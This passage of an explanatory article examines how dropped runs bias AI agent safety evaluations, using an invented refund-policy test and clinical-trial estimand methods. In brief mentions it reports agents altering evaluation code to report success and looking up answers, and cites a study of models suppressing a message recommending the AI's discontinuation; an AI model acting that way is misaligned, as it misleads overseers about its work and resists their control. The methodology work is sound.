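# Dropped runs in AI safety evaluations: point estimates or bounds for the effect of a safety intervention

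## Assignment, uptake and completion in a test of a safety intervention

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to read files, send messages, edit databases or issue refunds. Developers and outside evaluators test agents by giving them tasks in a simulated workplace and scoring what they do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the common terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success, a grader is the logic that scores the result, and an evaluation harness is the software that starts the agent, records its steps and collects the scores. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from start to score. Results vary between runs even with the same model and task, so evaluators make many runs and report rates.

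A safety intervention is a measure intended to make harmful or forbidden behaviour rarer, such as a second model that reviews each action before the agent carries it out, or a written policy that the agent can look up. Evaluators test an intervention by comparing runs with and without it. *RAIL Guard* (2026), a typical test of guardrails for agents, ran four models through 400 scenarios under each of several conditions, which gave 1,600 runs per condition. Agents made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of runs without a guardrail and in 8.1% of runs with a guardrail that evaluated only text.

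A gap of two and a half points is small compared with the share of runs that never produce a score. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of runs exhausted their budget before the agent submitted a solution. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analyses agents on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, excluded roughly 27% of the original trials because of infrastructure failures. A dropped run is one that evaluators assigned or started but that has no usable outcome in the analysis, whatever the cause. If an intervention changes which runs drop, or if the dropped runs would have had different outcomes from the rest, the rates among the remaining runs can be misleading.

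### Potential outcomes and the effect of assignment

Statisticians define the effect of an intervention through potential outcomes. For each run, Y(1) is the result if the evaluators assign the intervention, and Y(0) is the result if they do not. Y is 1 when the agent takes a prohibited action and 0 otherwise. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) code rule violations the same way in one of their experiments on coding agents, but they randomise at many points within a run. The simpler design assigns each run once, at the start.

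The effect on a single run is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because each run takes place under only one assignment. Giving the agent the same task again under the other condition doesn't reveal it either, because outputs vary and the second attempt is another run with its own pair of potential outcomes.

Averages are easier to come by. Let Z be 1 for a run assigned to the intervention and 0 for a control run. If a random number generator sets Z, assignment has no connection with the difficulty of the task, the chance element in the model's output or anything else that shapes Y(1) and Y(0). The unsafe rate among assigned runs then estimates the average of Y(1) over all runs in the experiment, and the unsafe rate among control runs estimates the average of Y(0). Their difference is the intention-to-treat effect:

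E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned the intervention, whether or not the run takes it up. The term comes from medical trials, in which patients do not always take the treatment their doctors intended for them. Agents do not always take up an assigned intervention either. *OpenCollab* (Hsu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of coding agents with single agents. Its intention-to-treat effect is the pass rate of all runs configured as a team minus the pass rate of the single-agent runs, so it includes the many team runs in which the lead agent ignored its teammates.

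*Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data* (Chaplin and Dwan, 2024) distinguishes two requirements of an intention-to-treat analysis: analysts must compare participants by assignment, and they must measure the outcome of everyone they randomised. Evaluators of AI agents can compare runs by assignment with almost no extra work because the harness stores the assignment, Z, but dropped runs violate the second requirement because their outcomes are not measured.

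### An invented test of a written policy

An invented example will make the problem concrete and will serve throughout. Evaluators want to know whether a written policy keeps an office agent from prohibited actions, such as paying a refund before a mandatory check. They start 2,000 runs and assign half of them at random to the policy. In an assigned run, the instructions tell the agent to consult the policy with a tool before it acts. In a control run the tool is absent and the agent has no other route to the text. Four variables describe each run:

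- Z is 1 if the evaluators assigned the run to the policy, and 0 if it is a control run.
- S is 1 if the agent consulted the policy. In control runs S is always 0.
- Y is 1 if the agent took a prohibited action, and 0 if it did not.
- R is 1 if the harness recorded and scored the outcome (a finished run), and 0 for a dropped run.

The evaluators see Y only when R is 1. They know Z for every run. They also know S for every run, because the harness logs each tool call as it happens and the log survives a crash.

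| Group | Runs | Finished | Dropped | Unsafe, among finished | Unsafe rate, among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned and consulted (Z = 1, S = 1) | 600 | 570 (95%) | 30 | 57 | 10.0% |
| Assigned and not consulted (Z = 1, S = 0) | 400 | 280 (70%) | 120 | 112 | 40.0% |
| All assigned (Z = 1) | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 150 | 169 | 19.9% |
| Control (Z = 0) | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 200 | 240 | 30.0% |

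An uptake of 60% is within the wide range that similar experiments have found. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which used a closely related design, support agents could reach company policy only through a tool and were required to consult it. They retrieved the policy in nearly every run. In *CodeCompass* (2026), a coding agent explicitly instructed to use a helpful graph tool did so 38% of the time. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, found that uptake depends heavily on the task. Models followed the prescribed procedure in 97% of sessions when asked for an audit trail, but in none when asked to open files one by one. Those models are now well out of date, so the exact figures matter less than how widely they vary.

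The pattern of dropping in the invented example also has precedents in trials with people. *Identification of complier and noncomplier average causal effects* (Nguyen, Carlson and Stuart, 2023) reanalyses a trial of a volunteering programme for older adults. Outcomes were missing for 10.1% of those who took part a lot, 30.2% of those who took part little and 26.3% of the control group. The corresponding figures in the example are 5%, 30% and 20%.

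### What happens when dropped runs are deleted

The usual analysis, called a complete-case analysis, deletes the dropped runs and compares the rest by assignment. Here it gives 169/850 = 19.9% against 240/800 = 30.0%, a difference of −10.1 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about −14.3 to −6.0. An evaluator could easily stop there and report that the policy cuts prohibited actions by a third.

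Randomisation made the two groups of 1,000 runs alike, apart from chance. It gives no such guarantee for the 850 and the 800 that finished, because finishing comes after assignment and may depend on it. Write R(1) for whether a run would finish if assigned to the policy, and R(0) for whether it would finish as a control run. The complete-case estimate then targets

E[Y(1) | R(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | R(0) = 1]

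The term on the left is an average over runs that would finish with the policy, and the term on the right is an average over runs that would finish without it. Because these may be different runs, the difference between the terms mixes the policy's effect on behaviour with its effect on which runs finish. In general, it is not the effect of the policy on any fixed set of runs.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Presence of Noncompliance*, state that deleting cases with missing outcomes does no harm if, within each arm, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to its value. This condition would hold by design if a coin toss decided which runs to drop. In practice, evaluators randomise assignment, but crashes, time limits and refusals determine which runs are dropped, so evaluators have to assume the condition, which the recorded data cannot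 confirm.

The table gives reason to doubt that the finished runs are representative. Runs that consulted the policy make up 60% of the assigned runs but 67% of the assigned runs that finished (570 of 850), and their unsafe rate is much lower. Deleting the dropped runs therefore leaves the assigned arm with a larger share of safer runs. Restoring the original 60:40 proportions raises the arm's unsafe rate from 19.9% to 22.0%, but this corrects only for the one difference visible in the logs. The control arm can't be checked in the same way because its runs had no policy to consult. Runs also drop less often in the assigned arm (15%) than in the control arm (20%). That gap is about three standard errors wide, so assignment probably affects completion. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the reporting guideline for randomised trials, lists a difference in the frequency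 or causes of dropout as a reason for concern. Equal frequencies alone would give little reassurance, because the policy could prevent some runs from dropping and cause an equal number of others to drop.

Suppose that every dropped run has an outcome that the harness failed to record. An arm's true unsafe rate is then the rate among its finished runs plus a correction, which is the share of runs dropped multiplied by the difference between the unsafe rates of dropped and finished runs (dropped minus finished). If the unsafe rate is 10 points higher among dropped runs in both arms, the corrections are 1.5 points for the assigned arm and 2 points for the control arm. These nearly cancel, so the effect changes from −10.1 points to −10.6.

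The point estimate can be wrong if the dropped runs in the two arms differ in kind. Control agents might often stall for lack of guidance and run out of time without doing any damage, while assigned agents might tend to crash while doing something reckless. If 20 of the 200 dropped control runs and 91 of the 150 dropped assigned runs would have ended in a prohibited action, each arm has 260 unsafe runs in 1,000 and the intention-to-treat effect is zero. Few evaluators would think this the most likely explanation, but it is consistent with every number in the table. The confidence interval doesn't account for this possibility because it allows only for chance variation, and ten times as many runs would narrow it around the same possibly wrong value.

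Careful experimental work on agents can leave the problem of missing outcomes open. Sawarni and colleagues list the assumptions that identify their causal effects: observed trajectories match the potential ones under the same assignments, assignment is random given the history so far, every relevant assignment has some chance of occurring, and trajectories do not affect one another. None of these assumptions covers trajectories without an outcome, and the confidence intervals treat completed trajectories as independent observations. Ignoring missing outcomes is harmless when almost all trajectories complete, but it would need justification with a fifth of the control arm missing.

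### Comparing only the runs that consulted the policy

A developer may object that the intention-to-treat effect is uninteresting. The agent never opened the policy in 400 of the assigned runs, so those runs provide little evidence about whether the policy works when an agent reads it. The developer might therefore compare only the assigned runs that consulted the policy with the control arm. Trialists call this a per-protocol analysis, and it gives 10.0% against 30.0%, a difference of −20.0 points. An as-treated analysis compares the runs that consulted the policy with all finished runs that did not, whatever their assignment, and gives 10.0% against 32.6%.

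Both calculations still delete the dropped runs, and they add another bias because S is determined by the agent's behaviour rather than by random assignment. Suppose that no runs are dropped and the policy is useless. In 60% of runs the agent is careful: it consults the policy if it can, and takes a prohibited action 10% of the time with or without it. In the other 40% the agent never consults the policy and takes a prohibited action 40% of the time. Each arm then has an unsafe rate of 22%, and the intention-to-treat effect is correctly zero. The per-protocol comparison is between the 10% rate in runs that consulted the policy and the 22% rate in the control arm, which makes the useless policy appear to reduce the unsafe rate by 12 points.

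*Analyzing a randomized trial on breast self-examination with noncompliance and missing outcomes* (Mealli, Imbens and colleagues, 2004) documents this kind of selection in a trial with the same layout as the invented example. Women in the control group had no access to a training course, and 55% of those assigned to the course attended. Before the course began, 64% of the eventual attenders had good knowledge of breast disease, compared with 44% of non-attenders, so the course cannot have caused that difference. Attenders were also more likely to complete the trial, with 79.7% answering the final questionnaire compared with 39.9% of non-attenders.

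Among AI agents, the selection can run in either direction. Hsu and colleagues warn against keeping only the runs in which agents collaborated, because agents solve easy tasks alone and seek help when stuck. The retained runs would then overrepresent hard tasks and make collaboration look worse than it is. In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) measured the share of relevant policies that agents opened in 6,750 runs of healthcare administration. Across all runs, agents opened a slightly smaller share in successful runs (27.6%) than in failed ones (29.5%). Within each of the three areas of work, however, they opened a larger share in successful runs, and in care management the difference was 82.3% against 62.9%. The mix of tasks had hidden this association. Even within an area, the association does not measure the effect of reading the policies, since whatever makes an agent read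 may also make it succeed.

In the same data, uptake was lower in dropped runs. Agents had opened 12.7% of the relevant policies in runs that ended in a harness fault and 22.6% in runs that timed out, looped or stopped, compared with 29.3% overall. This may be partly because a run that crashes early gives the agent little time to open anything. Whatever the reason, an analyst who selects runs on both uptake and completion selects on two things that happened after random assignment.

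More runs of the same design would not help, because runs would still drop and agents would still skip the policy in the same way. Which assumptions would justify a single number for the policy's effect, and what can evaluators conclude without them?

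## Why evaluation runs are dropped

Whether a point estimate is defensible depends largely on why the runs were dropped. A server failure before the agent produces any output is unrelated to how the agent would have behaved, but if a researcher discards a run after seeing the agent cheat, the outcome is missing because of what the agent did. Most causes fall between these two. The causes, ordered roughly from the weakest link with the agent's behaviour to the strongest, are outages at the model provider or computing cluster; limits on memory, time and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write); refusals; unreadable answers and failed grading; and exclusion by researchers.

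Whether an outcome goes missing depends on both the cause and how the evaluation software handles it. The software may respond to the same event by leaving the run out, scoring it as a failure, restarting it or halting the whole evaluation.

### What the software does with a failed run

Inspect is an open-source evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. By default, the first run to hit an error ends the whole evaluation, although the log keeps the runs already completed, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. Evaluators can instead tolerate a set number or proportion of errors, or have Inspect continue however many occur. Failed runs then receive no score, and a warning appears on the screen. Inspect retries failed runs only on request, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*. The invented test of a written policy, which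 loses 350 of its 2,000 runs, could never finish under the default settings. Its evaluators would have to relax them, and their choice of settings would partly determine how many outcomes were missing.

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* illustrates the consequences with four runs. One gives a correct answer, one gives an incorrect answer, one ends in a scoring error, and one receives a verdict from a grader model that the Inspect software cannot read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because it counts only the correct and incorrect answers in the denominator. If the error had occurred while the agent was still working, the evaluators could have chosen to score the work done by then. If they had done so and that work had been scored as incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3.

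When a run fails with an ordinary error, Inspect stores the error message with the run. The message may not reveal the original cause. UK AISI's change log lists a bug in which an error lost the exception that the software was already handling when the error arose. If the evaluation process itself dies, for example in a power failure, the log file lacks any finished runs that had not yet been written to it. Evaluators then have three days to recover them from a separate database. Other tools can leave no record of failed runs at all. For example, LangChain, which makes software for building and testing agents, documents a setting that skips logging them. An analyst who received only the logged runs of the invented test would see 850 assigned runs and 800 control runs, and could not tell that each arm had started with 1,000.

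Readers of a benchmark score can rarely find out how many runs failed. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular repositories of evaluation and training code, and none of them reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. They chose the repositories by judgement, to cover coding and web benchmarks, general evaluation libraries and frameworks for training models. For each one, they read how the code in a version from April 2026 handled errors, timeouts and unreadable output. They rated 11 entries as absorbing serious failures into the score, 31 as dropping them without a visible counter, and 9, including Inspect, as logging them somewhere other than beside the score. There are 51 entries because one repository handles failures differently in two parts of its code.

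These labels are rough. For example, the group of 31 includes aider, a coding assistant whose benchmark counts a crashed run as unsuccessful, so a crash lowers the score and leaves no gap in the data. The audit covers how the code would handle a failure, not how often failures happen, and its sample was chosen by judgement, so it cannot support an estimate for evaluation code in general. It does show that identical events produce different data in different benchmarks. The table's examples come from Masters and colleagues and, for Inspect, from its own documentation, including UK AISI's *Setting Limits*.

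| Event | Software that leaves the run out of the score | Software that counts the run as unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| The run reaches its time limit | AgentBoard | Inspect, in nearly all cases |
| The harness records an error | AgentBench | aider |
| The agent submits nothing | SWE-bench | Inspect |
| The grader's verdict is unreadable | MT-Bench | promptfoo |

### Outages at a provider or cluster

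When a provider's service goes down, or a cluster cannot start the agent's simulated workplace, the harness receives an error instead of a response. The log often contains little beyond the error message, because the agent had hardly begun. It seems natural to treat such losses as harmless, and a team at UK AISI explained its reasoning for doing so, but few other evaluators do.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how often 23 language models took unsanctioned actions, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They built 11 simulated work settings and varied 12 features, including whether the AI's goal conflicted with the company's and whether the instructions warned against misaligned behaviour. They set each feature at random for every run, collected 628,653 runs and estimated each feature's effect with logistic regression.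 About 6% of runs (roughly 40,000) failed. A further 1% failed at first but succeeded after an automatic retry.

They argue that failures can affect the conclusions only if the failures more often remove runs that would have received a particular score. They name two patterns that would meet this condition. In the first, the model's output causes the failure. For example, a particular action might crash the environment, or long outputs might lead to large requests that fail more often. In the second, failures occur at random moments or on random requests, but run length is correlated with outcome.

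Random failures can bias an evaluation even though nothing the agent does triggers them, because longer runs are more likely to fail. If each turn has a 1% chance of failure, a run of 10 turns fails about 10% of the time, and a run of 40 turns about 33% of the time. If agents need many turns to do something forbidden, forbidden actions will be underrepresented among the finished runs.

To check for either pattern, Järviniemi and colleagues scanned the error messages. Over 95% of the failures came from external infrastructure, such as the step that fetches a model's API key, and not from the evaluation environment. They also inspected the errors by hand and found that every new run would fail for a brief period, after which the failures would stop completely. They therefore expected that most failures had occurred at the start of a run, before the model produced any output, and so could not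 have depended on the outcome.

The error messages are good evidence against the first pattern, since an agent cannot cause a missing key. The bunching of failures in time is good evidence against the second pattern, since a constant risk per turn would spread them over the whole period of data collection. Each run's features were assigned at random, so an outage that stops every new run removes runs with and without a goal conflict in about the same proportions. The comparison between them should still be valid even if outages affected some models more than others, because the regression gives each combination of model and setting its own baseline.

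Järviniemi and colleagues inferred when the failures happened and did not measure it. An outage may also end runs already under way, and long runs are more likely than short ones to be under way at any given moment. A count of the turns completed before each failure would show when it happened, and Inspect, which the team used, now stores that count for every run.

Up to 5% of the failures had some other cause. These make up at most 0.3% of all runs, which matters little beside the overall 21% rate of unsanctioned behaviour but could matter where such behaviour is rare. In one task, which tested whether a model would report an incident of AI self-exfiltration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to do so in 123 of 9,844 runs, or 1.25%. If another 0.3% of runs had dropped there and all involved unsanctioned behaviour, the true rate would be about 1.55%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers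 cannot rule it out because the team does not break the failures down by feature. The 6% probably also leaves out refusals and runs that reached a limit, because Inspect does not treat either as an error by default.

The same reasoning would not justify ignoring the dropped runs in the invented test, where control runs dropped more often than assigned runs. If the evaluators alternated between the arms, outages that struck before the agent acted should have affected both arms at about the same rate, so some runs probably dropped for reasons that arose after the agent had started work. If they ran the control arm on Monday and the assigned arm on Tuesday, outages on Monday could explain the whole gap.

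### Memory, time and token limits

An agent's commands usually run in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's memory. If the container exceeds its hard memory limit, the container manager kills it, and the harness records an error. Time and token limits tend not to cause errors. In Inspect, for example, they end the run early, and the scorer judges whatever state the agent has reached, nearly always as incorrect. The log keeps the number of turns and, if the evaluators set a token limit, the tokens used. In a test of prohibited actions, an early stop would more often produce a score of "safe", because the agent may not have reached the prohibited refund.

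Whether a run hits a limit depends partly on the machine and partly on the agent. A limit on clock time includes time spent waiting for a busy provider, so Inspect offers a separate limit on working time that excludes most waiting. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because the model service's response times vary, though the company has not measured this formally.

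Anthropic measured the effect of memory and processor limits by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting capped each task at the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. Infrastructure errors fell at every step as the limits loosened, from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest setting to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a cap. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points over the full range, but not in step with the fall in errors.

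As resources increased to three times the recommended level, errors fell by 3.7 points, while the change in the success rate stayed within noise (p = 0.40). Anthropic argues that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent ran out of memory while exploring and was never on course for a correct solution. The flat success rate is weak evidence for this by itself. If half of the rescued runs had succeeded, the rate would have risen by less than 2 points, and scores in this range of settings varied by nearly that much. The explanation relies more on what the engineers saw in the runs, but they don't report how many runs fit this pattern. If they are right, deleting the crashed runs would have made the model look better than it was.

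Beyond that point the pattern reversed, with errors falling by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer ended in an error had succeeded, more than 2 points of the increase must have come from runs that had previously finished and failed. Ample memory let agents install large software packages and run memory-intensive subprocesses and test suites. In a task that required fitting a statistical model, some AI models first installed the standard Python data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. Whether a run stayed within the limit therefore depended on the agent's strategy. Removing the limit made the test easier as well as more reliable, so raising limits is not a straightforward remedy for dropped runs.

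The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, where tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with 10 runs each, five times the baseline memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Neither experiment recorded rule violations, so they don't show whether agents that exceed their limits are also more likely to do something prohibited.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that did not affect the scores, including a time limit of eight hours for every task. The most advanced models now rarely or never run out of time. The maintainers describe the remaining errors as mostly refusals and outputs that exceeded the token limit, but give no counts. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, had trouble staying within its maximum output and used 21.6 billion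 tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Better infrastructure therefore reduces the number of errors, but those that remain have more to do with the model.

### Refusals and content filters

A model can decline a task in words or stop engaging with it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls these hard and soft refusals, and reports that benchmarks score both as failures. Providers can also block a request with a classifier, a separate program that screens for dangerous content. The harness then receives a technically successful response whose stop reason is "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The response may be empty, and it usually carries a category such as cyber or biological harm. If a refusal arrives after the model has written part of its answer, Anthropic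 advises developers to discard that part.

A harness that checks only for errors will miss a refusal, because nothing has crashed. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as ordinary model output. The agent tries again or stops, and the run proceeds to scoring. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that the usual score of zero is indistinguishable from a genuine failure at the task. In a test of prohibited actions, the same run would probably count as safe. Evaluators can make Inspect treat refusals as errors, but the first refusal then stops the whole evaluation unless they also set Inspect to tolerate errors.

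Another model may also answer in place of the one under test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent evaluators met this problem in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the evaluation company Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so deleting the refused questions would have removed whole subjects from the test.

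Substitution can be hard to spot in the data. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The software switched to Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the change in a separate log event, not in the response. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those that Opus 4.8 took over, but the tasks differed as well as the model. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Fable 5 (Anthropic's report on how it tested the model) states that Fable 5 refused in 20.9% of Terminal-Bench trials and Opus 4.8 took over midway. A count of missing scores would not include these trials.

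A safety intervention can itself provoke refusals. One of Anthropic's categories covers requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and a common trigger is an instruction to fill in a reasoning section before answering. Evaluators testing whether agents behave better when they write out their reasoning for a monitor might give that instruction only to the assigned arm. This would cause refusals in the assigned runs that don't occur in the control runs.

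### Unreadable answers and failed graders

Software may be unable to read the agent's answer or the grader's verdict on it, and Inspect handles these cases differently. If the answer is not in the requested format, the scorers that extract answers mark the run as incorrect and store the reason "invalid response format". If a grader model returns a verdict that the software cannot interpret, the run stays unscored, and the log keeps the grader's output with the reason "grader failed". Inspect does not retry the grader automatically, but evaluators who keep the transcript can have it graded later without a new run.

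Summary counts can hide these failures. Evaluators often attempt each task several times, and Inspect by default averages the attempts before it counts the unscored results. A task with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt therefore appears fully correct, with an unscored count of zero. The results for individual attempts still show the gap, so an analyst needs those. Some other software handles unscored results more crudely. Masters and colleagues found that MT-Bench, in which a model rates conversations, turns an unreadable rating into −1 and removes it before taking the mean. In VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, an unreadable verdict raises an error that removes the task from the output.

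A grader failure can depend on what the agent did, even if it looks like a technical fault, because the grader reads the transcript. A long or bizarre transcript may be more likely to make it fail. A grader model can also refuse, and Inspect has settings to handle refusals. If a provider's classifier blocks the grader from reading transcripts in which the agent attempted a cyberattack, the missing outcomes will come from the worst runs. Losing ten such runs out of 1,000 would hide one percentage point of the unsafe rate, whereas an outage that removed 60 runs at random would leave the expected rate unchanged. None of this work measures how often graders fail for such reasons, so evaluators would need to check the affected transcripts.

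### Exclusion after reading a transcript

Sometimes the software works as intended and the run receives a score, but a researcher who reads the transcript concludes that the score is invalid. Kirgis and colleagues collect documented reasons to doubt scores. Agents have found answers to cybersecurity challenges in online blogs, looked up the future state of a codebase in its version history and altered evaluation code so that it reported success. Errors can also lower scores. A scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark, and overly strict grading led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on another. In their own analysis of a customer-service benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused an underestimate of nearly 50% in how reliably agents succeeded in five attempts out of five.

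Researchers may respond by removing a whole task or by removing single runs. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired 19 tasks and removed eight others: two that all the latest models solved every time, two that provoked refusals, two with public solutions and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. In a randomised test, removing a task removes its runs from both arms, regardless of what the agent did in either. The comparison remains fair for the remaining tasks but covers a narrower range of work.

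Removing single runs is riskier, because the person who decides has usually seen the result and may know which arm the run came from. The reason for excluding a run can also be the behaviour that the safety test is meant to count. Suppose an office agent forges the record of a mandatory check so that it can pay a refund. A researcher might discard the run because the agent tampered with the environment, which would delete a prohibited action from the data. If the written policy makes such tampering rarer, the control arm will lose more of its unsafe runs than the arm given the policy, and the policy will look less effective than it is.

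Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guidance for a public collection of tests built on Inspect, recommends storing the exit reason and duration of each run. Software can record those automatically, but a researcher has to write down a decision to exclude a run. If the excluded runs are kept with their original scores and the reason for each exclusion, another analyst can add them back to the analysis and see whether the result changes.

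## Missing outcomes and outcomes that never existed

The cause of a drop also determines whether there is any outcome to recover. Consider three runs from the invented test of a written policy, all of which count as dropped:

- **Lost log.** The agent pays a refund without the mandatory check. A disk failure then destroys the log before anyone can score it.
- **Early stop.** The provider's service fails on the second turn, before the agent has opened the customer's file.
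- **Refusal.** The agent declines to handle the refund, and the harness treats the refusal as an error and ends the run.

Only the lost log is a plain missing-data problem. The agent took a prohibited action, so Y is 1, but the evaluators don't know it. In the early stop, the agent did nothing prohibited, but it had no opportunity to, so a score of 0 would not be evidence of good conduct. In the refusal, the evaluators know what the agent did and only have to decide how to score it.

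All three runs have R = 0, so they look the same in the table of results. The intention-to-treat effect averages Y(1) and Y(0) over all the runs in the experiment, which makes sense only if both exist for every run. Evaluators therefore have to decide what Y means for a run that stopped, and so choose an estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate.

Medical statisticians met this problem in trials where patients die before researchers can measure their quality of life. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes are Truncated*, call such an outcome "truncated by death" and argue that it is not missing, because no value exists. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Broken Randomized Experiments by Principal Stratification*, contrast this with a patient who leaves a trial after moving to another city and still has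 a quality of life, which nobody records.

One data set can contain both kinds of gap. Frumento, Mealli and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating the Effect of Training on Wages in the Presence of Noncompliance*, reanalysed a trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Participants without a job had no hourly wage. Others had missed the follow-up interview, so their employment and wages were unknown. The team coded an undefined wage as an asterisk and an unrecorded one as a question mark. For the missed interviews, they relied on an assumption about why people missed them. For the undefined wages, they narrowed the question to the effect on wages among people who would enrol if offered a place and would have a job with or without the training.

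*E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the FDA's edition of an international guideline, makes this distinction for drug trials. It defines an intercurrent event as one that happens after treatment begins and affects how the measurements are interpreted or whether they exist. Death is an example, but withdrawal from the study is not, because it leaves data missing without changing what the researchers wanted to measure. The FDA asks researchers to choose the estimand before they design the trial, and allows different strategies for different events. Evaluators could likewise treat outages one way and refusals another, provided that the logs record when and why each run stopped.

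The simplest strategy, called treatment policy, uses the final outcome whether or not the event occurred. It would suit a run in which a second model takes over after a refusal, if the evaluators consider the second model part of the system under test. It cannot be applied to a run that the event ended, because that run has no later outcome.

### The effect if every run had finished

Under a hypothetical strategy, Y is the value the outcome would have taken without the intercurrent event. For an early stop, that is the result the same run would have had with a working provider. This outcome is defined but unobserved, so the early stop becomes a missing-data problem, like the lost log. This estimand will usually suit evaluators who want to know how the policy affects an agent that works without interruption.

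The strategy requires a clear account of the imagined conditions. The FDA warns that an effect "if all subjects had been able to continue" is not well defined until researchers explain how the subjects would have continued. If an outage ended a run, the imagined condition is simply a working server. If a memory limit ended it, "if the run had finished" could mean with a little more memory or with no limit at all, and the results would differ. In Anthropic's experiment with Terminal-Bench, agents given ample memory adopted different strategies and solved more tasks.

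Refusals fit the strategy worst. A refund agent that would not have refused is a different agent, and its behavior may not matter to anyone deploying the real one. The FDA has a similar reservation about patients who stop taking a drug because of its side effects. It may not be useful to ask how they would have done if they had continued, because being unable to tolerate the drug is itself evidence against it.

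The related while-on-treatment strategy scores only what happened before the event. For the office agent, the outcome would be whether it had taken a prohibited action by the time the run stopped. But if control runs stop sooner than assigned runs, control agents have less time to do anything prohibited, and a useless policy could appear harmful. Evaluators who choose this estimand should report how long runs lasted in each arm.

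### Runs that would finish under either assignment

Instead of imagining an outcome for every run, evaluators can restrict the question to runs that would have one in both arms. With R(1) and R(0) again standing for whether a run would finish with and without the policy, the estimand is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R(1) = 1, R(0) = 1]

Runs that would finish under either assignment form the always-finishing stratum, the counterpart of patients who would survive under either treatment. Assignment does not affect which runs belong to this stratum, because membership depends on what would happen under both assignments. The runs that actually finished in each arm are a different group, and comparing them instead can reverse a conclusion.

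Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, demonstrates this with an invented trial. A fifth of patients would survive either way, with a quality of life of 900 if treated and 700 if not. Two-fifths would survive only if treated, with a score of 600. Another fifth would survive only if untreated, with a score of 800, and the rest would die in any case. The treatment raises quality of life by 200 points in the first group, the only one where both scores exist. But treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors 750, which suggests that the treatment lowers quality of life. The treated average is lower because the treatment keeps many frail patients alive.

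In the test of the written policy, 85% of runs assigned to the policy and 80% of control runs finished. Ignoring chance, the always-finishing stratum therefore makes up between 65% and 80% of all runs. It is smallest if the 15% that would drop with the policy and the 20% that would drop without it are entirely different runs. If the policy never causes a drop, the stratum is exactly 80%. About 50 of the 850 policy runs that finished would then have finished only because of the policy, but we couldn't tell which ones. Trimming bounds, described later, limit the effect by considering which runs those might be.

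Rubin's preferred remedy is to collect, before treatment, information that predicts both survival and the outcome. In the invented trial, initial quality of life differs so sharply between the four groups that it identifies each patient's group. An evaluator might use a task's length or how often earlier runs of it crashed, but it seems unlikely that any variable would sort runs this cleanly.

Even a perfect estimate for this stratum could miss much of what a safety evaluator cares about, because if reckless agents tend to crash their own environments, the stratum leaves out many of the most dangerous runs. The FDA suggests stating the proportion of patients in the stratum, which would at least show how much of the experiment the estimate covers. Fleming (2025) objects to using principal strata, hypothetical strategies or while-on-treatment strategies for a trial's main outcome, because all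 three rely on what happened after randomisation.

### Composite outcomes

A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. In the FDA's example, a patient who stops a drug because of toxicity counts as not successfully treated. The strategy suits refusals, which evaluators of an office agent might score as safe. A run that crashed because the agent deleted files without permission could count as unsafe.

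Such scores depend on value judgements as well as facts. Rubin objects to giving dead patients a quality of life of zero, because that assumes how much worse death is than a poor quality of life, and patients may disagree about this. Similarly, if an agent refuses every refund, scoring its runs as safe records that it did no harm but leaves out that it was useless.

Evaluators who do not know why runs stopped may apply one rule to all of them. In the invented test, the two obvious rules give these results:

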